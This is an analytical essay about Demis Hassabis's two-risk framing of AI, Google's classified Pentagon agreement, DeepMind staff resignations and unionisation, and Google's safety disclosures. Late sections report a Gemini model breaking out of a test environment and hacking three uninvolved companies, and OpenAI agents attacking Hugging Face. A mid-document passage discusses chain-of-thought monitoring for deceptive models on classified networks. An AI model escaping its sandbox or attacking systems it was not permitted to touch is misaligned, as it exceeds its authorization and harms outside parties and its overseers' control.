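In his essay, Hassabis asked what meaning and purpose would be after AGI and how the human condition might change. He wrote that technologists alone should not settle such questions. He had also told Axios in February 2025 that managing the changes in society would take effort even if the industry developed AI safely. In these remarks he acknowledges that safe systems could still leave serious problems, but he discusses how people will live without asking whether they will still make the important decisions.

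Hassabis's plans for Google's products make the question more pressing. He described to CNN a universal assistant that would do routine chores and recommend books, films and "maybe even friends to meet". He said this would enrich people's lives, and for many users it might. But suppose the assistant had about 950 million daily users, as many as the Gemini app has monthly. If it changed one decision a day for one user in a thousand, it would change about 950,000 decisions a day. Even a slight bias in its advice could affect what people across a whole society read or whom they meet.

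### Bias and deepfakes

Hassabis leaves the harms that AI already causes off his list because he reserves his attention for more severe ones. Some of these existing harms would fit his two categories. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, clearly fit his idea of misuse. Bias can count as misalignment under the broad definition that his company's researchers use.

In the July essay he recommended digital watermarks for AI-generated images but did not describe the harm they were meant to prevent. The dangers he described at Stanford in May 2026 were designed pathogens and cyberattacks, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026).

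Hassabis suggested at Stanford how governments might handle more ordinary harms. He wanted regular independent tests of frontier models, and he wanted existing regulators to keep overseeing AI in fields such as driving and medicine. The medical regulator would then handle a hospital AI system that misdiagnosed women more often than men. This division of work is sensible if the regulator has enough staff who understand AI, but it leaves gaps where no strong regulator exists. A victim of deepfake pornography, for example, may have nobody to turn to except the police.

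### The case for naming only two

A short list has advantages. A minister who hears two dangers in a ten-minute meeting will probably remember both, but may forget most of a list of twelve. A narrow request is also easier to accept, and Hassabis was trying to persuade governments that could not agree even on weak declarations.

The two-risk framing also emphasizes harm that people might be unable to repair. A government can compensate workers who lose their jobs and change its policy if the first attempt fails, but it has no such remedy after a pandemic that kills millions or the loss of control over a system more capable than its makers.

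Engineers can also work on both misuse and loss of control, for example by building filters or monitoring agents, while the term "concentration of power" does not suggest anything specific for them to build.

These arguments are a better reason to leave out bias than to leave out structural risk. A nuclear war that began because AI had made missiles easier to find would be as catastrophic as an engineered pandemic, and it would involve neither a malicious user nor a runaway system. Hassabis's researchers cannot easily create new institutions, but he has spent years asking governments to create them, so the practical argument is also weaker for him than for them.

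Hassabis could keep the list short and still cover much of what it leaves out by adding one sentence about the race whenever he names the two risks. The July essay shows that he can do this and still be easy to follow.

### Does the pair leave out the company?

A more pointed criticism is that Hassabis locates the danger outside the company that builds the technology. His wording gives this some support. Bad actors are other people, and "AGI risk itself" sounds as though it comes from the technology rather than from anyone's decision to build or release it. He could have described the same danger by saying that a company, possibly his own, might release a system before it understood how to control it.

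But loss of control is still a failure by the developer, whatever Hassabis calls it. His Standards Body would examine Google's models as well as everyone else's. He also doesn't seem to blame only outsiders. In Dublin in October 2026, he warned that hacks by AI agents could become major incidents "if we don't do more work as an industry, as individual companies and governments", according to The Indian Express.

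A structural account would not necessarily be harder on Google. Readers of the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* discussed disasters that nobody intends but that more careful people could have prevented. Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, commented that calling something an accident can still assign blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. By that reasoning, a chief executive who says his company is locked in a race may sound less to blame than one who says his company's product could go out of control.

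The criticism is therefore only partly right. Hassabis includes his industry among the possible causes of harm, but mainly when its security or its control over a model fails. He says much less about the harm a company might do when its model works as intended and a customer, such as a bank, an employer or an army, uses it legally. His remark at Davos about junior jobs is an exception, because he said he could already see the effect at DeepMind.

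## Military contracts and DeepMind's lost promises

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 under an agreement that, according to Hassabis, specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 over its military work, quotes this wording in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

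Journalists have described the promise a little differently. Time reported in 2024 that it covered military and surveillance uses, while the magazine's 2025 interview with Hassabis mentioned military and weapons purposes. A program that translates intercepted phone calls would break a ban on intelligence work but perhaps not a ban on weapons. In every version, though, the promise covered military use, and Google now sells DeepMind's models to armed forces.

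### How the promises narrowed

A buyer's promises to a company it acquires are hard to enforce, because the people most likely to complain will soon work for the buyer. DeepMind's leaders hoped an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their technology. According to Time, the board met only once, and a general Google policy soon replaced it.

Hassabis and his colleagues then tried to make the laboratory more independent. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a plan for a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected it. Time reports that the bid failed in 2021, two years before Google merged DeepMind with its other AI group. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory lost more of its independence when Hassabis stepped down as CEO in August 2026.

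Hassabis concluded that he should rely on people more than on structures. He told his biographer that he had at first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", so that it would not depend on anyone's good intentions. He later worked to build trust inside Google and keep a seat "at the table", where he could help decide safety questions as they came up. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

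The history of the ethics board gives him some reason for that doubt. But Turner argues that an executive who takes part in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board member, and also has company shares and friendships with colleagues to consider. A board can also publish its disagreements, while an executive who loses an argument in private usually leaves no record of it.

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google gave up the work. It then publicly committed to AI Principles that ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Turner says the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract the same year.

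DeepMind also signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge not to help anyone build, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg signed it too, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

The AI Principles allowed much more than the 2014 promise had. They permitted technology that might cause harm if Google decided that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They barred Google from selling weapons, but it could still sell cloud computing and general-purpose AI to armed forces. By 2024 Google was selling DeepMind's technology as part of its cloud services to several governments and their armed forces, including Israel's defence ministry.

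| Date | Commitment | What it ruled out | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Condition of the sale to Google | Military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Google sells the technology to armed forces |
| After the sale | Independent ethics board | Nothing specific; it was meant to govern uses | Met once |
| 2018 | Pledge by DeepMind, Hassabis and others | Taking part in or supporting lethal autonomous weapons | Turner argues that Google's 2026 Pentagon agreement breaks it |
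| 2018 | Google's AI Principles | Weapons meant mainly to injure people; surveillance that breaks international norms | Google removed both exclusions in February 2025 |

### The 2025 revision and Hassabis's defence of it

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new AI Principles that no longer excluded weapons and surveillance. The post justified the change by citing global competition for AI leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch condemned the change.

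Two months later, Time asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military work for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied. He said the world had become much more dangerous and people could no longer take for granted that democratic values would win. Google therefore needed to work with governments, he said, and doing so also helped it work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

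He added that open-source models were now nearly as good as the best closed ones. He distinguished this widely available technology, which he considered a commodity, from work Google does specially for a government. For that work, he wanted to choose fields where his company was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He considered it "a moral duty" to help there.

Hassabis also insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental rule had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

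Turner thinks this cannot be true, because Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Hassabis has a narrow defence, since the 2018 principles already called for weighing benefits against risks and the new ones still do. But Google had removed the list of things it would refuse to do regardless of the result. It still has a policy, but outsiders cannot tell when Google has broken it. Turner makes a similar point when he says that nobody can violate a principle of deciding case by case.

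The argument about open-source models is also hard to reconcile with what Hassabis says about misuse, where he treats the spread of open models as a danger because anyone can repurpose them. When discussing military contracts, he seems to treat that spread as a reason why selling a general model to an army matters less. If an army could get nearly the same help from a free model, so could a rogue nation, and refusing to sell to that nation would achieve just as little. A year later the Pentagon put heavy pressure on American companies to supply their closed models, so it evidently did not think the free ones were good enough.

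### What Google agreed with the Pentagon

Google was already a large supplier to the Pentagon when the department asked for more. In 2025 the department had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with major AI companies, and that December it launched a Gemini-powered chatbot platform for all its staff. By March 2026 Google was supplying Gemini agents to the department's workforce of three million for unclassified work.

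The Pentagon also wanted AI on its classified networks, which its staff use for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. It asked companies to allow any lawful use of their AI. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which damaged its business with other customers, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI made agreements with the Pentagon.

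The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported on 28 April 2026 that Google had signed too. Chandni Shah of Reuters wrote that the news agency could not verify the report, but a source confirmed the "all lawful use" terms in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). On 1 May the department itself named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). There is little doubt that the agreement exists, but its detailed wording is known only through The Information's report.

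According to that report, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that without "appropriate human oversight and control", the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision ...". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

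Accounts differ on whether the sentence about surveillance and weapons is binding. IBTimes UK wrote that the contract "bars" those uses without human oversight. Google has said that its military agreements include restrictions on them, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* (2026). But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, points out in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* (2026) that "should not" differs from "shall not" and imposes no obligation that Google could enforce.

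Bullock's reading fits the reported wording better. A company that wanted a binding limit would normally use binding words, and would not add that it had no right to veto the customer's decisions. The word "lawful" sets a limit, but Bullock notes that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can be lawful in some circumstances. The surveillance clause also covers only domestic surveillance, not surveillance of people in other countries.

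Even a binding version might allow a great deal, because the contract's limit depends on what "appropriate" oversight means. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, said the phrase does not necessarily require a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to give human operators at least five seconds to think, since otherwise they may approve whatever the system suggests. An operator who took five seconds over each target could still approve 720 an hour. If the system were wrong about 2% of them, the operator would approve about 14 mistaken targets every hour.

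Under the clause on filters, Google agreed to change its safety mechanisms on request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. Bullock thinks Google may have to remove any safeguard that interferes with a lawful purpose. But OpenAI's contract may be weaker than the company claims, since some analysts also found wide loopholes in that one.

Google may also be unable to see what the Pentagon does with its models. Managers reassured staff that the military would only have access through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. Turner thinks this is misleading, because classified networks have no connection to Google's data centres. He guesses that Google delivers servers that run Gemini inside the military's own network. If so, Google could not screen requests or close the account of someone who abused the model, and its misuse policy relies on both.

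The same isolation weakens the safeguards against loss of control. Google's Frontier Safety Framework mentions monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs that it is deceiving people. Turner does not want Google's engineers to read military secrets, but he worries that the military won't have people trained to do this monitoring. A misaligned model on such a network would have less supervision than one that serves the public, and it would be closer to powerful people and weapons. Turner hopes that the military and the government's AI testers will learn to do the monitoring.

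Google defended the agreement as a normal contribution to national security. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the company said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies doing this work. A spokesperson told Axios that Google still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The company also called the agreement an amendment to an existing contract.

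Google does refuse some military work. Turner acknowledges that it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But reviewers can only weigh a project's benefits and harms if they know what the customer intends to do. They could assess the drone contract because its purpose was clear, but an agreement that allows any lawful purpose gives them much less to assess.

### How the staff objected

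DeepMind's staff had begun to organise two years earlier. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military access to DeepMind's technology. They also asked for an investigation into whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, and for a new body to prevent military use. They were reacting to reports about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel, although they wrote that the letter was not about any particular conflict.

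Google replied that Nimbus was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that customers had to obey Google's terms of service. Three months after the letter was sent, Google had met none of the letter's demands, four people told Time. Several employees also told the magazine that Google has little insight into how governments use its cloud, so it may not be able to check whether they obey the terms.

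In April 2026 hundreds of employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reported more than 560 signatures and The Decoder more than 600. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly. The signatories argued that Google cannot know what happens on a classified network, so it could be sure of avoiding harm only by staying off such networks. Turner signed, though he wanted to allow some uses, such as missile defence.

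News of the agreement came out within hours. Google did not announce it to staff, and many learned of it from news stories that colleagues shared in group chats. The company later told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so, according to Fortune (2026).

Google had dropped Maven under similar pressure in 2018, but its employees had less influence this time. The company could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. If Google had refused, it would have lost the contract without preventing the use, because its rivals would do the work. Given what happened to Anthropic, it might also have been punished.

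Some employees turned to a trade union. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% supported seeking recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* (2026). Only union members voted, so the result does not show how many of the London staff agreed. The members wanted Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore the old exclusions for weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

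On 20 May Google DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported. The talks did not settle the matter, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which handles such disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google DeepMind said it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had "acted in good faith from the outset", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

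By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon. But *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports the company's position that a union could bargain only over matters like hours and holidays, not over which contracts staff should work on. If the company is right about the law, the union could win the vote and still have no formal say over Pentagon contracts. It might still have influence, because the researchers are hard to replace and Google would not want them to strike.

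René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned over the agreement and said management had lost its moral compass. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, left in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left the same month. She had joined in 2023 and first worked on AI to route electricity more efficiently. She objected to what armies could already do with AI, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who had quit over fears that it might one day turn against humanity.

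In response to the October resignations, Google said it reviews public-sector contracts through "a consistent process" that includes checking them against its AI Principles. It added that staff can raise concerns through dedicated channels and that it forbids retaliation.

### What Turner says happened when he wrote to Hassabis

Turner had tried one of the less formal channels. His account gives only one side, and he wrote it after resigning in protest, but it is detailed and he admits where he is guessing.

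Turner began with Jeff Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose an agreement that allowed mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner hoped Dean would also threaten to resign. Meanwhile, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon. It included binding limits and a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days but could not block it. A yearly report to AI staff would list any cases in which managers overruled the body.

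Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body, and on 1 April 2026 Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they did not reply at first, and one then referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. Google signed the agreement before the end of April.

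Turner does not know why the senior staff never evaluated the proposal, and he acknowledges there may have been a legitimate reason. His account shows that Hassabis answered and passed the proposal on, but not what Hassabis said to Pichai or whether he argued against the agreement.

Turner judges Hassabis mainly by the result. Hassabis had given up on formal independence in return for a say in decisions like this one, yet the agreement contained no binding limit. That is fair evidence that he had little influence on this question or chose not to use it. But Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, so Google may have had to choose between weak terms and no agreement. The comparison with OpenAI is more damaging, because it suggests that Google could have kept control of its filters and still signed.

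It is harder to say whether Hassabis broke the 2018 pledge. A defender could argue that a contract doesn't support autonomous weapons just by failing to prohibit them. Turner replies that Google has given up its power to object and is knowingly supplying a military that wants such weapons. He thinks people who signed the pledge should explain how staying is consistent with it, say they no longer hold to it, or leave. Dean left in August, though Turner notes that nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon.

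### Who counts as a bad actor?

Hassabis describes the danger of misuse in terms of who the user is, from a lone individual to a rogue nation. Google makes that judgement about its ordinary customers, and it can refuse them, filter their requests and close their accounts. Under the reported terms of the Pentagon agreement, the government decides which lawful uses are acceptable, and its own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful.

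Suppose a defence department legally buys the phone location records of a million residents and has Gemini rank them by how likely they are to join a protest. Hassabis would presumably call this misuse if a rogue nation did it, and the people on the list would be in much the same position if the United States did it. In the American case, Google could say that its AI should not be used that way, but it might never find out, and it could not stop the work if the government's lawyers approved.

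An allied government's use of a system can therefore count as misuse if the word describes what someone does with the system rather than what kind of person they are. Some DeepMind employees had already made that judgement about the Pentagon. They called it "not a responsible partner", citing the war with Iran and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* (2026).

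Legality is a better test of misuse than harm alone, since an army that shoots down a missile aimed at a city is also using force deliberately. But legality fails as a test when the law is older than the technology. Turner points out that American surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Analysts once had to read records one at a time, which limited how many people a government could watch. An AI model removes that limit without any change in the law.

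Google's own safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, does not replace DeepMind's lost promises. Being excellent at choosing targets or profiling citizens would not by itself bring a model to a critical level in any of the framework's three misuse domains.

There is still a serious argument for leaving the decision to the government. American voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain the Pentagon, but Google's executives are unelected. If Hassabis could veto military operations, a private company would have a power over national defence that many people would find more alarming than the present agreement. He also has a point that democracies need good technology to defend themselves against countries that won't hesitate to use it.

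But declining to supply a particular use gives a company much less power than a veto over operations would, because the government can buy from someone else or build the system itself. Turner accepts, for the sake of argument, that the West must compete with authoritarian states, but says Google could still have sold the Pentagon AI for defensive uses only. Elections and courts are also a weak check on secret uses, because voters cannot punish a government for a surveillance program they don't know about.

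A law could deal with part of this by setting limits for every supplier. Google would then not lose a contract to xAI for insisting on the limits, and elected politicians rather than company lawyers would set them. When Google signed, Congress was far from passing such a law, according to Axios, though campaigners hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence bill. The Standards Body that Hassabis proposed three months later would not replace such a law, because testing a model before release could not show how the Pentagon later used it.

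## Product competition and what DeepMind's leaders say in public

Alphabet is publicly traded, so a remark by one of its executives can move the share price, help a competitor or be cited in a lawsuit. Such a company can influence what its leaders say in several ways, most of which don't involve asking anyone to lie. Lawyers and communications staff can review a text before it appears. Securities law requires the company to warn investors about risks to the business. The company can hold back a research paper, publish a safety report after releasing the product it describes, or stay silent about an incident. It also decides who holds each post, and so who speaks for it.

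### Lawyers, press officers and the annual report

Review is the hardest of these to document because drafts usually stay private. The best-known case at Google predates the merger that created Google DeepMind. In December 2020, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Google's researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain sensitive topics. In at least three cases, reviewers asked researchers not to portray Google's technology negatively. Those rules concerned research papers by Google's scientists, so they show that Google has edited how its staff describe AI, but not that anyone has edited what Hassabis says.

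Alphabet filed its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K* (2026), on 5 February. In the heading of the AI risk section, it warns investors of "reputational harm and increased liability exposure". The section lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, copyright infringement, defamation, privacy and the protection of minors, among other risks. Alphabet also says its AI tools may have unintended effects on human rights and employment. The section does not mention weapons or a system that escapes its operators.

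Alphabet's annual report does cover misuse, but mostly misuse that harms Google. The term "bad actors" refers there to people who manipulate Google's advertising and hosting systems to make money by fraud. Alphabet also warns that AI may increase the risk of cyberattacks, including attacks in which criminals impersonate its senior managers.

This doesn't prove that Alphabet privately disbelieves Hassabis. A risk section covers what could hurt the company's finances, and it helps protect the company if shareholders later claim they weren't warned. An engineered pandemic would hurt every company, so Alphabet has little reason to mention it specifically.

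The list in Alphabet's annual report includes discrimination and employment, neither of which is one of Hassabis's two main risks. His answer would look more like the report if lawyers had written it, but they might still be happy with what he said. A plaintiff could quote a remark by him about discrimination by Google's current products, while a warning about systems that don't exist yet creates no such problem. His silence on present harms fits both a legal motive and his own view that severe harms matter more.

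### Papers and safety reports that came late

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish, including by delaying generative AI papers that the company considered strategic for six months. When Hassabis told Semafor in January 2026 that he regretted the industry's growing secrecy, he did not mention those rules. He recalled a time when the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom were good friends.

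Hassabis disagreed with an argument that Semafor's reporter had often heard from people at the leading laboratories, that secrecy does no harm because staff change employers so frequently and take their ideas with them. The argument also applies only to companies that can hire those people. A regulator or university laboratory that cannot match their salaries has to wait until the ideas are published.

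The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro arose after Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google published a short one about three weeks later. It justified the delay by calling the release experimental. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to report publicly on what its models could do and how it assessed their risks.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking this promise. The campaign group PauseAI released the letter, and Time reported on it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It also told Time that Britain's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its public release.

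Google did not require the evidence about the model's safety to be ready when the model was released, so users could not read about any dangerous abilities before trying it. The delay was short, at three weeks, and Google has since published far more, including the long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

Google took longer to confirm Gemini's break-ins at three companies. They happened in May 2026, and Google confirmed them on 18 September. It did not know about them until the testing firm told it in late July, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, and it said nothing in public until The Wall Street Journal asked.

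Google argued that it did not need to disclose the incident because it had caused no damage, and compared it to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. The comparison is poor because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws, and the three companies the model breached had not. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, objected that models were "doing actual cyberattacks", according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*.

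Two days before Google's confirmation, OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents and six previously undisclosed cases of misalignment. OpenAI was under more pressure to be open because its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Still, its decision to publish makes it hard to argue that competition forces a developer to keep quiet. Google told the three companies and the federal authorities about its incident, but withheld from the public the chance to judge it.

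Hassabis published his July essay about two weeks before Google heard of the break-ins, so he could not have mentioned them in it. Google had known about them for several weeks when he publicly backed a slowdown on 13 September, but it is not public whether he knew too.

### How Google fell behind in 2026

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and briefly led the field. OpenAI was worried enough to declare a "code red", according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Nine months later, Google's strongest released model was Gemini 3.6 Flash. It ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index kept by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

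Gemini 3.5 Pro was supposed to close the gap. Google unveiled it at its developer conference in May and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing at the start of August. Nolan counts three missed deadlines.

Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's decision in the summer of 2025 not to make coding a priority. One of them said the company had been busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while competitors built coding agents. The same engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and watching people burn out. Google acknowledged that it had to improve at coding and agentic work.

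Senior people were leaving at the same time. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. On 5 August Jeff Dean left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. Cai notes in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had led Gemini's development together until recently, and Google lost all three in about two months.

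Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Google is an investor. Dean told The New York Times that outside Google he and his colleagues might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He was talking about scientific research, not warnings or safety, but after 27 years at Google, he regarded the finances of a listed company as a limit on what he could decide there.

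### The handover to Kavukcuoglu

Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory from Hassabis on 5 August, with the title of senior vice president rather than CEO. He reports to Sundar Pichai. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would work on research and strategy related to AGI's effects on society and would have few direct reports.

Alphabet's shares fell around 5% during the day, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), and closed 4% lower, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Investors learned about Hassabis's change of role and the four departures together, so the fall doesn't show how much either concerned them. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that Google said the two moves were unconnected and did not attribute the change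 in leadership to delayed models.

Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". People inside Google had commercial reasons to welcome the change. Some former colleagues had told Reuters the year before that Hassabis often put science ahead of revenue, and three people said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective. His allies denied that he neglected the business. Senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to companies and governments, cheered Kavukcuoglu's appointment, and Cai's source expected Kavukcuoglu to steer Gemini more towards products.

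According to The Information, the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory day to day and Hassabis would remain its public face. Kavukcuoglu's appointment as Google's chief AI architect in 2025, about a year before the handover, supports the claim that he already ran the laboratory. Reuters said he then began reporting directly to Pichai and prepared to move to California, although as chief technology officer he still reported to Hassabis.

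Until August, the person who warned in public about loss of control also had formal authority over the laboratory, but he now advises the person who has that authority.

Several DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the handover moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The facts in both accounts may be accurate, since most senior staff can remain in London while the executive above them works near Pichai.

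What DeepMind's leaders say about risk probably depends more on their reporting to Pichai than on their being based in London. An executive who answers to him has the same quarterly results to worry about in London as anywhere else. Google's internal oversight of AGI includes an AGI Futures Council, which the company says is made up of its senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. People responsible to shareholders therefore help oversee the work that Hassabis says could go badly wrong.

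### What Hassabis has said as chair

If Hassabis had been holding back because he was CEO, he might have become blunter after leaving the job. The first real test of this came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in an essay for the industry to improve its models more slowly. The next day Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", although the details needed work, and he connected it with his own proposal for a standards body. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* has the full three-sentence post.

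Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) points out that Hassabis made no such commitment for Google and preferred a watchdog outside the company, with the government observing. There is a case for that design because Anthropic hires its own evaluators, but Google could have done both.

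As chair, Hassabis may no longer have been able to make the offer, because admitting evaluators would affect the laboratory's daily work, which is Kavukcuoglu's responsibility and ultimately Pichai's. Leaving the post may have made it easier for Hassabis to support a slowdown but also made his support less influential.

In Dublin that October, he suggested that developers should probably test new models in offline sandboxes first, according to NDTV's *AI Could Cause Major Security Incidents In 2 Years*. Google had confirmed Gemini's own escape less than four weeks earlier, so the advice applied to his company as much as to any other. Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* quotes him as also wanting to "asymmetrically power the defenders" by letting them use new systems to fix software before general release. The recommendation is sensible, but it also matches the launch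 plan Google had announced for Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before.

Hassabis had asked for flexible certification. At the same summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further, calling for new laws and criticising "this allergy that some in the industry have to regulation", The Indian Express reports. Microsoft is also a listed company that sells AI, so an executive of such a company can ask for binding rules.

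### Four explanations for naming two risks

Outsiders could explain why Hassabis regularly names misuse and loss of control as AI risks in at least four ways. More than one explanation may be true, but each leads to different expectations about when he would speak, what he would say and who else would say it.

| Explanation | What it would mean | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate caution | Alphabet's interests shape the answer | Vague statements as CEO, franker ones later; calls to slow down mainly when Google is behind |
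| Personal conviction | He believes these are the worst dangers | The same concerns before Google bought DeepMind, and some willingness to bear a cost |
| Tactics towards governments | He chooses what officials will act on | Wording and remedies that change with the audience |
| Common industry language | He uses his field's usual categories | The same pair from rivals and from people outside companies |

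The July essay is the best evidence against the view that corporate caution limits what Hassabis says in public. He was still CEO when he proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, including his own company. A company that only wanted him to be careful would be unlikely to have encouraged that proposal.

That evidence has two weaknesses. Hassabis published the essay 22 days before the handover, and Pichai told staff that the two had "been long discussing" the new role, according to memos they released. Hassabis may therefore have written the essay knowing that someone else would soon have to deal with the consequences. Google was also behind at the time, and a slowdown hurts the leading companies more than it hurts one that is trying to catch up.

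Hassabis's earlier statements help with the second weakness. When he told Semafor in January that slower progress "may be a good thing", Google appeared to be pulling ahead of its competitors. At Davos the same month, he said he would support a pause if everyone joined. He favoured a slower pace both when Google was doing well and when it was doing badly, which one would not expect if he were simply protecting its position. He became more specific as Google fell behind, moving from welcoming a shortage of memory chips to proposing an institution. But AI systems had also become more capable by then, which could plausibly explain his growing concern.

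Pichai's remarks also suggest that Alphabet permits more than mild language. On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's shareholders, called the underlying risk of catastrophe "actually pretty high", though he was optimistic that humanity would deal with it. His description is stronger than Hassabis's "non-zero".

Corporate caution better explains why Hassabis leaves out harm from products that work as intended and the power that AGI would give its owner. Frank answers on those subjects would hurt Alphabet most.

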